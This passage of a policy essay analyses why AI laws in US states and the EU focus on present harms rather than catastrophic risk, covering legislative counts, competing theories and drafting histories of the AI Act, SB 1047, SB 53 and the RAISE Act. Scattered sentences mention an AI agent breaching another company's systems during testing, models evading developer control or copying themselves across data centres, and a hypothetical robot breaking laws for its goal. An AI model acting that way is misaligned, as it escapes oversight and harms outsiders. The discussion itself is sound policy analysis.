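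The percentages are also less exact than they look. Finance, the smallest category, has 0.4%, which is less than one of the 210 bills. The percentages fit a total of about 239 entries, so some bills may be counted under more than one heading. On that basis, privacy would have four entries and frontier models seven, and moving two entries from frontier models to privacy would reverse their order.

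The bills that passed covered a different mix of topics from the bills proposed. Five of the twenty new laws that placed direct duties on companies were about chatbots. No state passed a new general law on high-risk AI like the one Colorado adopted in 2024.

### State laws in 2026

Chatbots then became the most common topic. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026. Of these, 14 (about 13%) concern companion chatbots, which are programs that act as a friend or partner. Most of the 14 build on 2025 laws in California and New York, which require warnings that the chatbot is not human and steps to deal with self-harm and sexual content involving minors.

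At least six more laws restrict how health insurers use AI, and others deal with pricing, professional licences and disclosure to consumers. The university counts laws on data centres separately and found 28 in the same six months, twice as many as on companion chatbots. Brennen describes a general move towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, which federal pressure on the states may have encouraged.

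Whether a harm is already happening can't by itself explain which laws pass. Brennen also reports that broad protections against discrimination by algorithms almost entirely collapsed after Colorado cut back its own law, even though discrimination is as much a present harm as sexual deepfakes are.

Frontier laws remained rare. By 1 July, Connecticut had enacted its whistleblower provision and Illinois's legislature had passed SB 315. Other states had introduced similar bills but had not enacted them.

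Counts of state AI laws vary by source. For 2025, MultiState counts 144 and New York University counts 159, even with data-centre laws left out. That gap of 15 is more than seven times the number of frontier laws passed that year. Frontier laws are rare by either count, but combining the two sources would make small year-to-year changes hard to interpret.

### Counting risks in EU law

Counting laws makes little sense for the European Union, because one act contains most of its AI-specific rules. The MIT project doesn't solve this problem, since most of AGORA's documents are American. Researchers have instead counted the kinds of risk that EU texts mention.

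*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) is the best-known count, but it is already out of date. It compared eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 company policies. Its researchers read every line themselves, choosing not to use language models, and grouped 314 specific risks into 45 broader categories. They found 23 of the 45 categories in the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Counting only risks for which the AI Act imposes mandatory requirements, they found seven.

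The EU counts of 23 and seven cover different texts, so the drop between them is not a fair measure of how many risks the EU mentions but does not regulate. The 23 come from the AI Act and the GDPR and include risks that appear only in non-binding recitals. The seven come from the AI Act alone, although the GDPR's articles also bind companies. The researchers describe the seven as the Act's banned and high-risk categories, which suggests that they left out its duties on models with systemic risk. They finished before the Act took effect and more than a year before the code of practice listed weapons and loss of control as risks that signatories must examine.

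AIR 2024 also shows how much a result can depend on how researchers divide risks into a list. It counts each combination of a type of privacy violation and a type of sensitive data as a separate risk, so misuse of health data and misuse of location data are counted separately. Privacy therefore accounts for 72 of its 314 specific risks, or 23%. In MIT's list, privacy is one risk out of 24, or 4%. Neither percentage measures the importance of privacy, because both depend on how finely the list divides each risk.

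There is little newer work on the EU. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) links the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the technical sources of risk they are meant to control. This is useful for companies with high-risk products, but those requirements are separate from the Act's duties on general-purpose models.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores the AI Act on catastrophic topics. The Act gets 1.3 for alignment and control but only 0.5 for security and conflict, while Anthropic's own safety policy gets 2.3 on both. Across all the documents in the post, including company policies like Anthropic's, alignment and control averages 1.04, the highest of any category, compared with 0.67 for long-term and existential risk and 0.62 for information risks.

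Those scores are evidence against the idea that misinformation crowds out everything else. But they are weak evidence, because many of the Forum's readers already care about existential risk, and the averages mix binding law with promises that companies can revise. The comparison with Anthropic also reflects less badly on the laws than it seems to, because a company policy devoted to catastrophic risk should outscore a general law on that subject, and Anthropic's policy scores only 0.3 on economic risks.

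### Privacy laws that are not AI laws

Counts of AI laws understate privacy because much of the privacy law that applies to AI doesn't mention it. A company that trains a model on Europeans' personal data must comply with the GDPR, which legislators wrote years before chatbots became popular. AGORA usually excludes such general laws. Gluck and colleagues describe several changes that US states made through existing privacy rules: Texas amended its biometric privacy law to address AI training, Connecticut updated its consumer data law, and California's privacy agency wrote regulations on automated decisions.

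Leaving out laws that aren't specifically about AI also leaves out some law on catastrophic risk. Making a biological weapon is a crime whether or not a chatbot helps, and the export rules that the US government used against Anthropic's models in June 2026 were not AI laws either. But these laws mostly punish the attacker or keep technology from foreigners, while privacy law regulates the ordinary conduct of the companies that build and use AI. A complete count would therefore probably raise the total for privacy more than the total for catastrophic risk.

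Even a complete count would treat minor and major laws alike. One entry in AGORA is a section of a flood-forecasting act that deals with research fellowships at the National Weather Service and mentions AI as a possible research topic. A simple tally counts it the same as a major executive order on AI. SB 53 is also counted as one of 144 laws, although it governs how the largest developers handle the risk of mass death, and many of the other 143 place no duties on AI companies.

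## Theories of why lawmakers favour present harms

Only two of the 144 AI laws that MultiState counted in the US states in 2025 dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models. Five factors could explain why so few did: the incentives of elected officials, the lack of measurements, the legal tools already available, the limits on each legislature's powers, and rivalry between countries. These explanations could all be true, but they lead to different predictions, so evidence can favour some over others.

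### Visible victims and short terms of office

One theory is that lawmakers favour present harms because these already have victims, unlike a disaster that hasn't happened. The victim of a sexual deepfake, for example, can testify at a hearing, and the victim's family can vote.

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, builds a general theory on this difference. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains from using it while everyone shares the damage. Societies can learn to prevent that, because the damage keeps recurring. Rare catastrophes offer no such lessons, and Wiener names three reasons why people neglect them:

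- *Unavailability.* People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and an unprecedented disaster supplies none.
- *Mass numbing.* Concern does not grow in proportion to the number of deaths, so a million victims can move people less than one victim with a name.
- *Underdeterrence.* The threat of a lawsuit or a fine works poorly against a disaster that could bankrupt the company responsible or destroy the courts.

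Short terms of office make the neglect worse. Judge Richard Posner made this argument after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, in The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability* (2006). A tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century kills an average of 2,500 a year, easily enough to justify a cheap warning system. But it probably won't strike while any particular politician is in office.

Suppose that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $1 trillion in damage:

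expected cost per year = 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

chance of no disaster in a four-year term = 0.99^4 ≈ 96%

Suppose also that safeguards costing $2 billion a year would halve the yearly chance of disaster. They would prevent $5 billion in expected damage each year, a net gain of $3 billion. But over a four-year term, the official who introduces them would spend $8 billion and raise the chance of avoiding a disaster only from 96% to 98%. In about 98 terms out of 100, voters would see the cost of the safeguards but the outcome would be the same as without them. Over an 80-year lifetime without the safeguards, however, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 55%.

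This reasoning fits public spending better than it fits AI regulation. In a later version, quoted in The Dish's *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters* (2011), Posner says politicians hesitate because precautions mean higher taxes or fewer services for constituents. A law that makes a handful of AI developers test their models does little to raise taxes or reduce services. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suggest that governments may even be tempted to restrict AI companies, partly because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

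California's legislators also passed SB 53 before any AI catastrophe had occurred, despite their short terms. Three US states now have laws that cover models evading their developers' control. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had claimed that no government would consider rules on misalignment, in which AI systems act against human interests.

The part of the theory about visible victims holds up better, because it also explains differences among present harms. A rejected job applicant rarely learns that software made the decision, let alone that it was biased. That may be one reason broad protections against algorithmic discrimination have done much worse in state legislatures than laws on sexual deepfakes.

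Stone (2009) offers another explanation for neglect, that democracies insure too little against risks that differ from person to person. This may explain weak flood defences, since voters on high ground have little reason to pay for them. It explains less about the neglect of extinction risk, because extinction would kill everyone.

### Harms nobody has measured

If lawmakers need a measurement before they can set a standard, they will regulate the harms that researchers have already measured. To limit lead in drinking water, for example, a regulator needs to know how much harm different amounts do. Nobody has comparable figures for the chance that an AI model will help to kill millions of people.

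Economists call this problem Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from ordinary risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defines it as a situation in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI catastrophe is such a case. They write that a sound estimate can be based on similar past events, as in car insurance, or on a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, and forecasters' estimates of its probability often differ by orders of magnitude.

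Politicians have used the same argument. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues told California's governor that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. When the governor vetoed SB 1047, he also called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

Agencies can sometimes make a decision without exact numbers. In one of Sunstein's examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. An agency can adopt it without knowing any probabilities, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method fails when the possible harm ranges from nothing to human extinction, because the lowest benefit is then zero.

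Posner recommends using rough numbers even in such extreme cases. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reports his minimum estimate of the cost of extinction as $600 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then have an expected cost of $600 million, enough to justify a good deal of safety testing. But a one-in-a-billion chance would have an expected cost of only $600,000, and no one can show which probability is closer to the truth. A large enough disaster can also make almost any precaution look worthwhile. Some scientists once suggested there was a tiny chance that particle accelerators would destroy the Earth, and governments might have had to ban them under this approach.

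Others set probabilities aside and use the maximin rule, under which a decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, B is the sensible choice. The paper applies similar reasoning to government and supports precautions against worst cases.

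The rule works in Gardiner's example partly because choosing B gives up so little. Banning powerful AI could mean giving up cures for serious diseases, and might prevent defenders from using AI against attackers. When both options carry grave dangers, officials cannot choose between them by a rule of avoiding danger, a problem Sunstein calls paralysis in *Paralyzing Principle*. Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle for this reason and returns to estimating costs and benefits. Doing nothing also relies on a judgment about how likely the disaster is, so officials cannot avoid using probabilities, even if they never write them down.

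Waiting for better evidence can keep a state from getting it. If a state refuses to make developers report dangerous incidents because it knows of few, it will continue to know of few without those reports. Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is also biased towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. For example, the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings before the tenth launch killed everyone aboard.

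Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence.

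Existing AI law largely follows this division. The EU bans some practices whose harm legislators understand, such as inferring employees' emotions, while its systemic-risk rules and the US state frontier AI laws mostly regulate process. Uncertainty therefore seems to explain the form of the rules on catastrophic risk rather well.

Uncertainty is a less convincing explanation for why there are so few process rules. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared governments on 15 kinds of process rule and policy. The EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States had fully adopted only one at the national level. Both had access to the same research, so something other than uncertainty must explain the gap.

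### Ready legal tools

Extending an old law is easier than writing a new one. Privacy law already defines personal data, gives agencies the job of protecting it and lets people complain when a company misuses it. Consumer law has long-standing tests for deception. Someone drafting a bill on chatbots and children's data can borrow from both. There is much less to borrow for a bill on loss of control of AI, because researchers and legislators haven't agreed on what the term means.

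Existential risk also lacks an injured plaintiff who could sue. Kolt (2024) gives two reasons why AI companies invest too little in safety: they face pressure to outpace competitors, and they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. Lawsuits can correct the second problem when the damage is modest, but they are a weaker deterrent against catastrophes.

Existing law also handles traceable harms better than diffuse ones. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when a vehicle fails, investigators can usually link the harm to the product. They contrast this with social media, where it is much harder to establish whether a feed damaged someone's mental health or a country's politics, and where regulators have been slow to act. If this explanation is right, misinformation should produce fewer effective rules than privacy violations, although both are present harms.

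Existing legal tools can, however, reduce the number of new laws. If an old fraud statute already covers a scam that uses a cloned voice, a legislature has less need to pass an AI fraud act. Hung and colleagues found that federal AI documents give finance and healthcare comparatively little attention, even though experts rate both sectors as highly vulnerable to AI risks. They caution that general laws and sector-specific rules may already provide protection. By the same logic, legislators should have more reason to write new laws on AI catastrophes, which few existing laws cover.

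Existing tools make rules on present harms easier to write, but states have also adapted existing institutions to catastrophic risk, even without a perfect model to follow. California and Illinois both send incident reports to emergency agencies that already existed. Lawmakers who wanted stricter controls could copy the licensing of medicines or nuclear plants.

### What each legislature has the power to do

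The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power. It passed the AI Act mainly under its power to harmonise rules in the single market, and used a data protection power for some provisions on biometric identification. National security remains the responsibility of the member states. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists the Act's official objectives as safe systems that respect fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, effective enforcement and a single market without fragmentation. These objectives include safety but not the prevention of attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

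US states have broad powers over consumer protection, crime and insurance, while the federal government runs the armed forces and foreign policy. If legal powers determined lawmakers' priorities, the EU and US states would write mostly market and consumer rules, and national governments would deal with weapons and security.

Some of the AI Act fits this account closely, especially its exclusion of military systems. But the idea that a commitment to rights determines EU priorities is open to dispute. *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (Mei and Sag, 2025) argues that EU technology law uses the language of rights as cover for managing systemic risks and keeping institutions stable. If this is right, the EU has no obvious reason to avoid regulating catastrophic risks, since a catastrophe would be the largest threat to stability. The paper's argument is about motives, though, and the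 treaties limit what the EU can do whatever its motives.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that legislatures have stretched their powers when they wanted to. The EU put duties covering weapons and loss of control into a single-market law. California and New York passed state laws that address mass casualties. Congress has ample power over interstate commerce and national defence, yet it has placed no such duty on developers. If limits on power were the reason lawmakers favour present harms, we would expect nearly the opposite. Those limits seem to affect how lawmakers justify a law, and what they exempt from it, more than whether they act.

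### Economic rivalry

Governments expect the strongest AI models to bring wealth and military power, so they may fear that slowing their own developers would let a rival country overtake them, especially if the rival adopts no similar limits. Lofgren and colleagues combined this worry with the argument from uncertainty in their letter, where they criticised SB 1047 for emphasising hypothetical risks and warned of unintended consequences for US competitiveness. AI companies stand to gain from the competitiveness argument, so its popularity may partly reflect their influence.

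Rivalry can also make countries reluctant to pay for protection that others would share. If one country's rules prevent a global pandemic, every country benefits, but that country's companies bear most of the cost. Posner observed that small countries may wait for large ones to act against global dangers, and that large countries may hold back to avoid rewarding them for waiting. By contrast, a law on sexual deepfakes protects the country's own residents and hardly slows the development of frontier models.

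Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rivalry between countries must weaken safety rules. They argue that when a country lets companies use AI carelessly, the accidents happen mostly in that country, so its government gains little from being lax. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because the effects of a power station accident were local.

The comparison leaves out the cases that matter most for catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument covers accidents but not deliberate misuse, and both an engineered pathogen and a model copying itself between data centres would cross borders. They also observe that talk of a US-China race is mainly about developing models, and that there is no similar rush to use them haphazardly. Since rules on catastrophic risk mostly apply to developers, rivalry should obstruct those rules more than rules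 on hiring software or chatbots.

California fits this explanation poorly. It has several of the world's leading AI companies and had more to lose than almost any other place, yet it passed the first US frontier law. In 2026 the EU kept its duties on the most capable models while delaying other parts of the AI Act. This is weaker evidence against the explanation, because few frontier developers are European and so the duties put few European companies at a disadvantage. The federal export directive of June 2026 fits the explanation very well, because it restricted only foreign users.

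### How evidence could separate the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible victims and short terms | Laws follow incidents with identifiable victims | Lawmakers act on a danger that has hurt nobody |
| Uncertainty | Firm limits on measured harms, testing and reporting for the rest | Lawmakers still avoid firm limits after good measurements appear |
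| Ready legal tools | New rules extend old statutes and go to existing agencies | Lawmakers create new definitions and agencies just as readily |
| Legal powers | The EU and US states regulate markets, while national governments handle mass-casualty risks | States act on mass-casualty risks before Congress does |
| Economic rivalry | Governments restrict uses and exports before their own frontier developers | A country with leading developers restricts them while its rivals do not |

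The first two explanations are hard to tell apart because an accident provides both a victim and a measurement. A worrying test result, however, provides only a measurement. The White House's reaction to Mythos supports the measurement explanation over the visible-victim one, since officials considered compulsory review before any disaster had occurred. But they settled for a voluntary scheme, so measurement was apparently not enough to produce a binding rule.

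### The case for putting present harms first

Many scholars think lawmakers are right to put present harms first, though the five explanations could suggest otherwise. The victims of fraud and sexual deepfakes exist now, and a good law can help them within months. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources.

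AI ethics scholars are also concerned about whose interests count. Fry argues that any definition of risk contains judgements about which losses matter, and that official definitions tend to reflect dominant groups and exclude marginalised ones. If officials ranked dangers only by expected deaths, faulty welfare software that cut off a few thousand poor families would always rank below a small chance of extinction, however certain and unjust the harm was. Some scholars also claim that talk of extinction distracts from such harms, a claim that experiments can test.

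Disagreement among experts strengthens the case for favouring present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which. Nuclear war is different because no amount of observation now will show whether it will happen.

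"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that a dangerously misaligned system is unlikely to gain much power. In its example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with something important. This argument assumes that early failures stay small. The OpenAI agent's breach of another company's systems gave a warning before the model's release, but it also showed that a failure in testing can affect outsiders.

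Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet, the greater dangers will come from people using it for their own ends, including discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the erosion of democracy. Strict limits on who may build powerful models could make some of these dangers worse by concentrating power in a few companies. A liberal state also needs to justify restrictions to people who reasonably reject the beliefs behind them, which is difficult when the belief is that AI may end humanity.

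In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan say that a restriction needs stronger justification if it responds to anticipated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoer or bypasses normal lawmaking. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

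Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For biological weapons, that includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They also support incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, because they think these would be useful however AI develops. Casper and colleagues, who worry more about unprecedented harms, support much the same measures.

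This overlap supports the claim that rules for present harms can build the capacity to handle larger ones, but only where the skills carry over. Investigating failures of medical AI gives an agency staff and reporting systems that it could use for a loss-of-control incident, whereas it learns very little about testing a model's ability to answer questions about pathogens by ordering websites to remove sexual deepfakes.

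The case for focusing on present harms is also narrower than some of its supporters suggest. In a review on the website Jotwell, a legal scholar notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments against drastic rules do not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes and other harms of existing systems. Someone could therefore accept all their claims about superintelligence and still want much stricter regulation of today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that misuse could do great damage, so their view is compatible with some law on catastrophic risk.

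### Harms that allow no second attempt

Societies usually regulate technology by trial and error. Cars crashed for decades before legislators required many of the safety features that are now standard, and the survivors benefited from what engineers had learned. Societies can't learn from extinction this way because no one would survive it. Wiener considers this, more than uncertainty itself, the best argument for acting in advance.

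Lawmakers who act too late on deepfakes can still pass a better law the following year, but they could not do so after an extinction. This is a reason not to put present harms first just because they are more certain. Even a threat that gives some warning may leave too little time, as Posner noted on The Becker-Posner Blog (2005), because effective measures may no longer be possible once the danger is immediate.

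*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Its writer still thinks some of their policy conclusions may be correct, because countries need to strengthen their defences as attackers improve.

How much precaution this justifies depends on what it costs. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) applies the idea of a financial option, in which an investor pays a small sum for the right to buy something later at a fixed price. A government that doesn't know how likely an irreversible harm is can similarly pay now to keep the ability to prevent it later. For AI, such options might include incident reports, trained inspectors and a tested method of shutting a model down. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, the government would have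 spent relatively little.

A ban on more capable models is a much more burdensome precaution, and it could itself do irreversible harm by delaying a treatment that would have saved lives. Wiener similarly warns about misplaced priorities and about measures against one catastrophe that make another more likely. The argument that there may be no second attempt therefore justifies keeping the power to stop a dangerous model, but it does not by itself show when a government should use that power.

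## What drafting records show about the choice of risks

A finished law shows little of what its drafters considered and rejected. Earlier versions, committee papers, votes and veto messages show what someone proposed, who objected and what changed. In the EU, California and New York, legislators seldom removed catastrophic risk from a bill once it was included, and more often cut what companies had to do about it.

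### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains that the Commission adapted the Act's system of checks from EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer shows that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. This approach suits a product with one intended use, such as a lift, better than an AI model that has many.

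Work on EU rules for general-purpose AI began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, was discussing such rules on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The French government, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, had drafted them for systems that perform tasks such as image and speech recognition.

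By 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, the Council's draft had a separate title for general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) explains that this was because another company might build a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. Some of the high-risk requirements would then apply, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the impact and adopted a further act explaining how. The explanation does not mention weapons or loss of control.

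The European Parliament went further in June 2023, when it adopted its version by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), an alliance of advertising lawyers. Parliament wrote the duties directly into the law and applied them to "foundation models", its term for models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The duties would apply before anyone built the model into a product. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act proposals introduce new obligations for foundation models* called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts.

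Existential risk was part of the public debate by then. *A law for foundation models*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, described leading experts' fear that such models could learn to act on their own, improve themselves and replicate. But its subtitle promoted the rules as a route to fairer competition. Fear of extinction may have added urgency, but the official reason, which the Council gave later, was that both institutions wanted to divide responsibility more fairly between the companies that build models and those that build products on them.

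### The objections of France, Germany and Italy

The negotiations nearly collapsed in November 2023. At a Council working group meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?*, Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of Parliament, said he would have put the chance of success that day at no more than 10%.

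France and Germany objected that the rules would hurt European companies such as Mistral, a French start-up. A joint paper from France, Germany and Italy added that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three governments wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act. They called this "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023).

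Neither reason depends on catastrophe being unlikely. The argument for regulating applications makes sense for hiring software, because the employer who uses it can check the results and answer for them. It makes less sense for a model that could help someone release a pathogen. A criminal using the model this way would ignore the AI Act, so a rule could usefully bind only the developer.

Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that the talks were still deadlocked on 27 November. The next day Spain, which by then held the presidency, circulated a compromise in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). All general-purpose models would have a few basic duties, models with systemic risk would have more, and companies could show compliance by following codes of practice.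 The draft already excluded research and development before a model's release, which is why it is uncertain today how the law applies to models that companies use only internally.

Several details changed between this draft and the final Act:

- The compute threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, which brought several times as many models within the rules.
- The duty to evaluate models now applies only to those with systemic risk, but it includes adversarial testing.
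- The definition of systemic risk lost the words "national security" and gained "public security" and "fundamental rights". National security is the member states' responsibility, so this change fits the theory that legal powers affect how lawmakers word a law.

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The three governments got codes of practice and light duties for most models, while Parliament got binding duties for the most capable ones. Few frontier developers are European, so limiting the stricter duties to the most capable models probably also eased the worry about companies like Mistral. This is an inference from the texts, because the Council's notes record governments' positions but not their private motives.

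Lawmakers can also add rules on present harms late. The Commission intended the Digital Omnibus of 2026 to simplify the AI Act, but the Parliament and Council used it to add the ban on AI systems for sexual deepfakes.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its supporters discussed extinction openly. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) begins with an open letter in which current and former AI company employees warn that loss of control could result in human extinction. The committee called the bill a strong framework for addressing that danger.

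The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. In the version of June 2024, a developer would have had to take these steps:

1. Before training, build the ability to shut the model down completely and write a safety protocol.
2. Before using or releasing the model, assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and add reasonable safeguards.
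3. From 2028, also obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.
4. Keep the model off the market if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The attorney general could have asked a court to order a model shut down or deleted after harm occurred or when a threat was imminent. None of the three state frontier laws that later passed includes this power. Fines could have reached 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, and 30% for later violations.

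The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, after amendments removed a proposed state division for frontier models, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Like the passage of SB 53, these votes count against the theory about short terms of office, because large majorities of legislators supported strict rules before the governor vetoed them. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

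In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. His other main objections were that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that rules should follow from empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

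In his veto message, Newsom contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He listed misinformation, deepfakes and threats to online privacy among the current risks. The message is unusually direct evidence of an official putting present harms first. But Newsom also wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve.

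The first two objections to the vetoed bill also apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed, because it too covers only very large models and ignores the setting in which a model works. Newsom had taken a step to address the third by convening a group of experts, whose June 2025 report formed the basis for SB 53. The other big difference was that SB 53 required much less of companies.

### What SB 53 lost before it passed

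*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models*, a background paper prepared by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee in May 2025, calls the risks of automated decision systems "concrete, common" and those of frontier models "speculative and remote". It adds that the consequences of frontier model risks could be catastrophic or even existential.

The committee cited different kinds of evidence for decision systems and frontier models. For decision systems, it cited a healthcare algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally at-risk white patients, and a hospital tool that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. For frontier models, it cited demonstrations. In one, MIT students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In another, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and it generated 40,000 potential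 chemical weapons in six hours.

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the frontier risks speculative but did not drop them. Two months later, it strengthened SB 53 by adding yearly audits and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats, according to its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Most of the cuts were made after these additions.

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as passed |
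|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No rule |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2030 | None |
| Report if someone steals a model's parameters | If this increases the risk of critical harm | Always | If it results in death or injury |
| Size of a catastrophe | "Mass casualties" or $500 million in damage | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |

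In its September analysis, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee attributes the narrowing of SB 53 to opponents' concerns and cites no new evidence that the risks were smaller than it had thought. Other changes reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. But the casualty threshold fell, so the final law covers smaller catastrophes than the July draft did.

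Legislators had little time to debate the cuts. The new text appeared only days before a hearing on 11 September, where each side had two witnesses with two minutes apiece, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate passed it the day after by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. SB 53 had nine fewer votes against it than SB 1047 in the Assembly, but only one fewer in the Senate. SB 1047 had enough votes to pass, so the weaker duties probably mattered most for getting the governor's signature.

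### How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the version that takes effect in January 2027. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, the original prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also required developers to report the theft or escape of a model's parameters if the incident showed an increased risk of such harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

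The version that New York's governor renegotiated requires less of companies but covers more kinds of catastrophe. It drops the ban on deployment and, like SB 53, leaves out most incidents that hurt nobody. But it lowers the casualty threshold for a catastrophe to just over 50 and adds catastrophes caused by a model that evades its developer's control.

### Colorado's discrimination law as a test case

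A simple preference for addressing present harms does not explain what happened to Colorado's AI law of 2024. The law required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. People already suffer from such discrimination, as California's background paper showed. Colorado's legislators nevertheless postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026.

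Other states were no keener. MultiState (2025) counted 33 broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's that year, along with 320 bills on deepfakes and a dozen on AI safety. These figures can be compared with the laws that passed:

| Type of bill in 2025 | Bills | Laws | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
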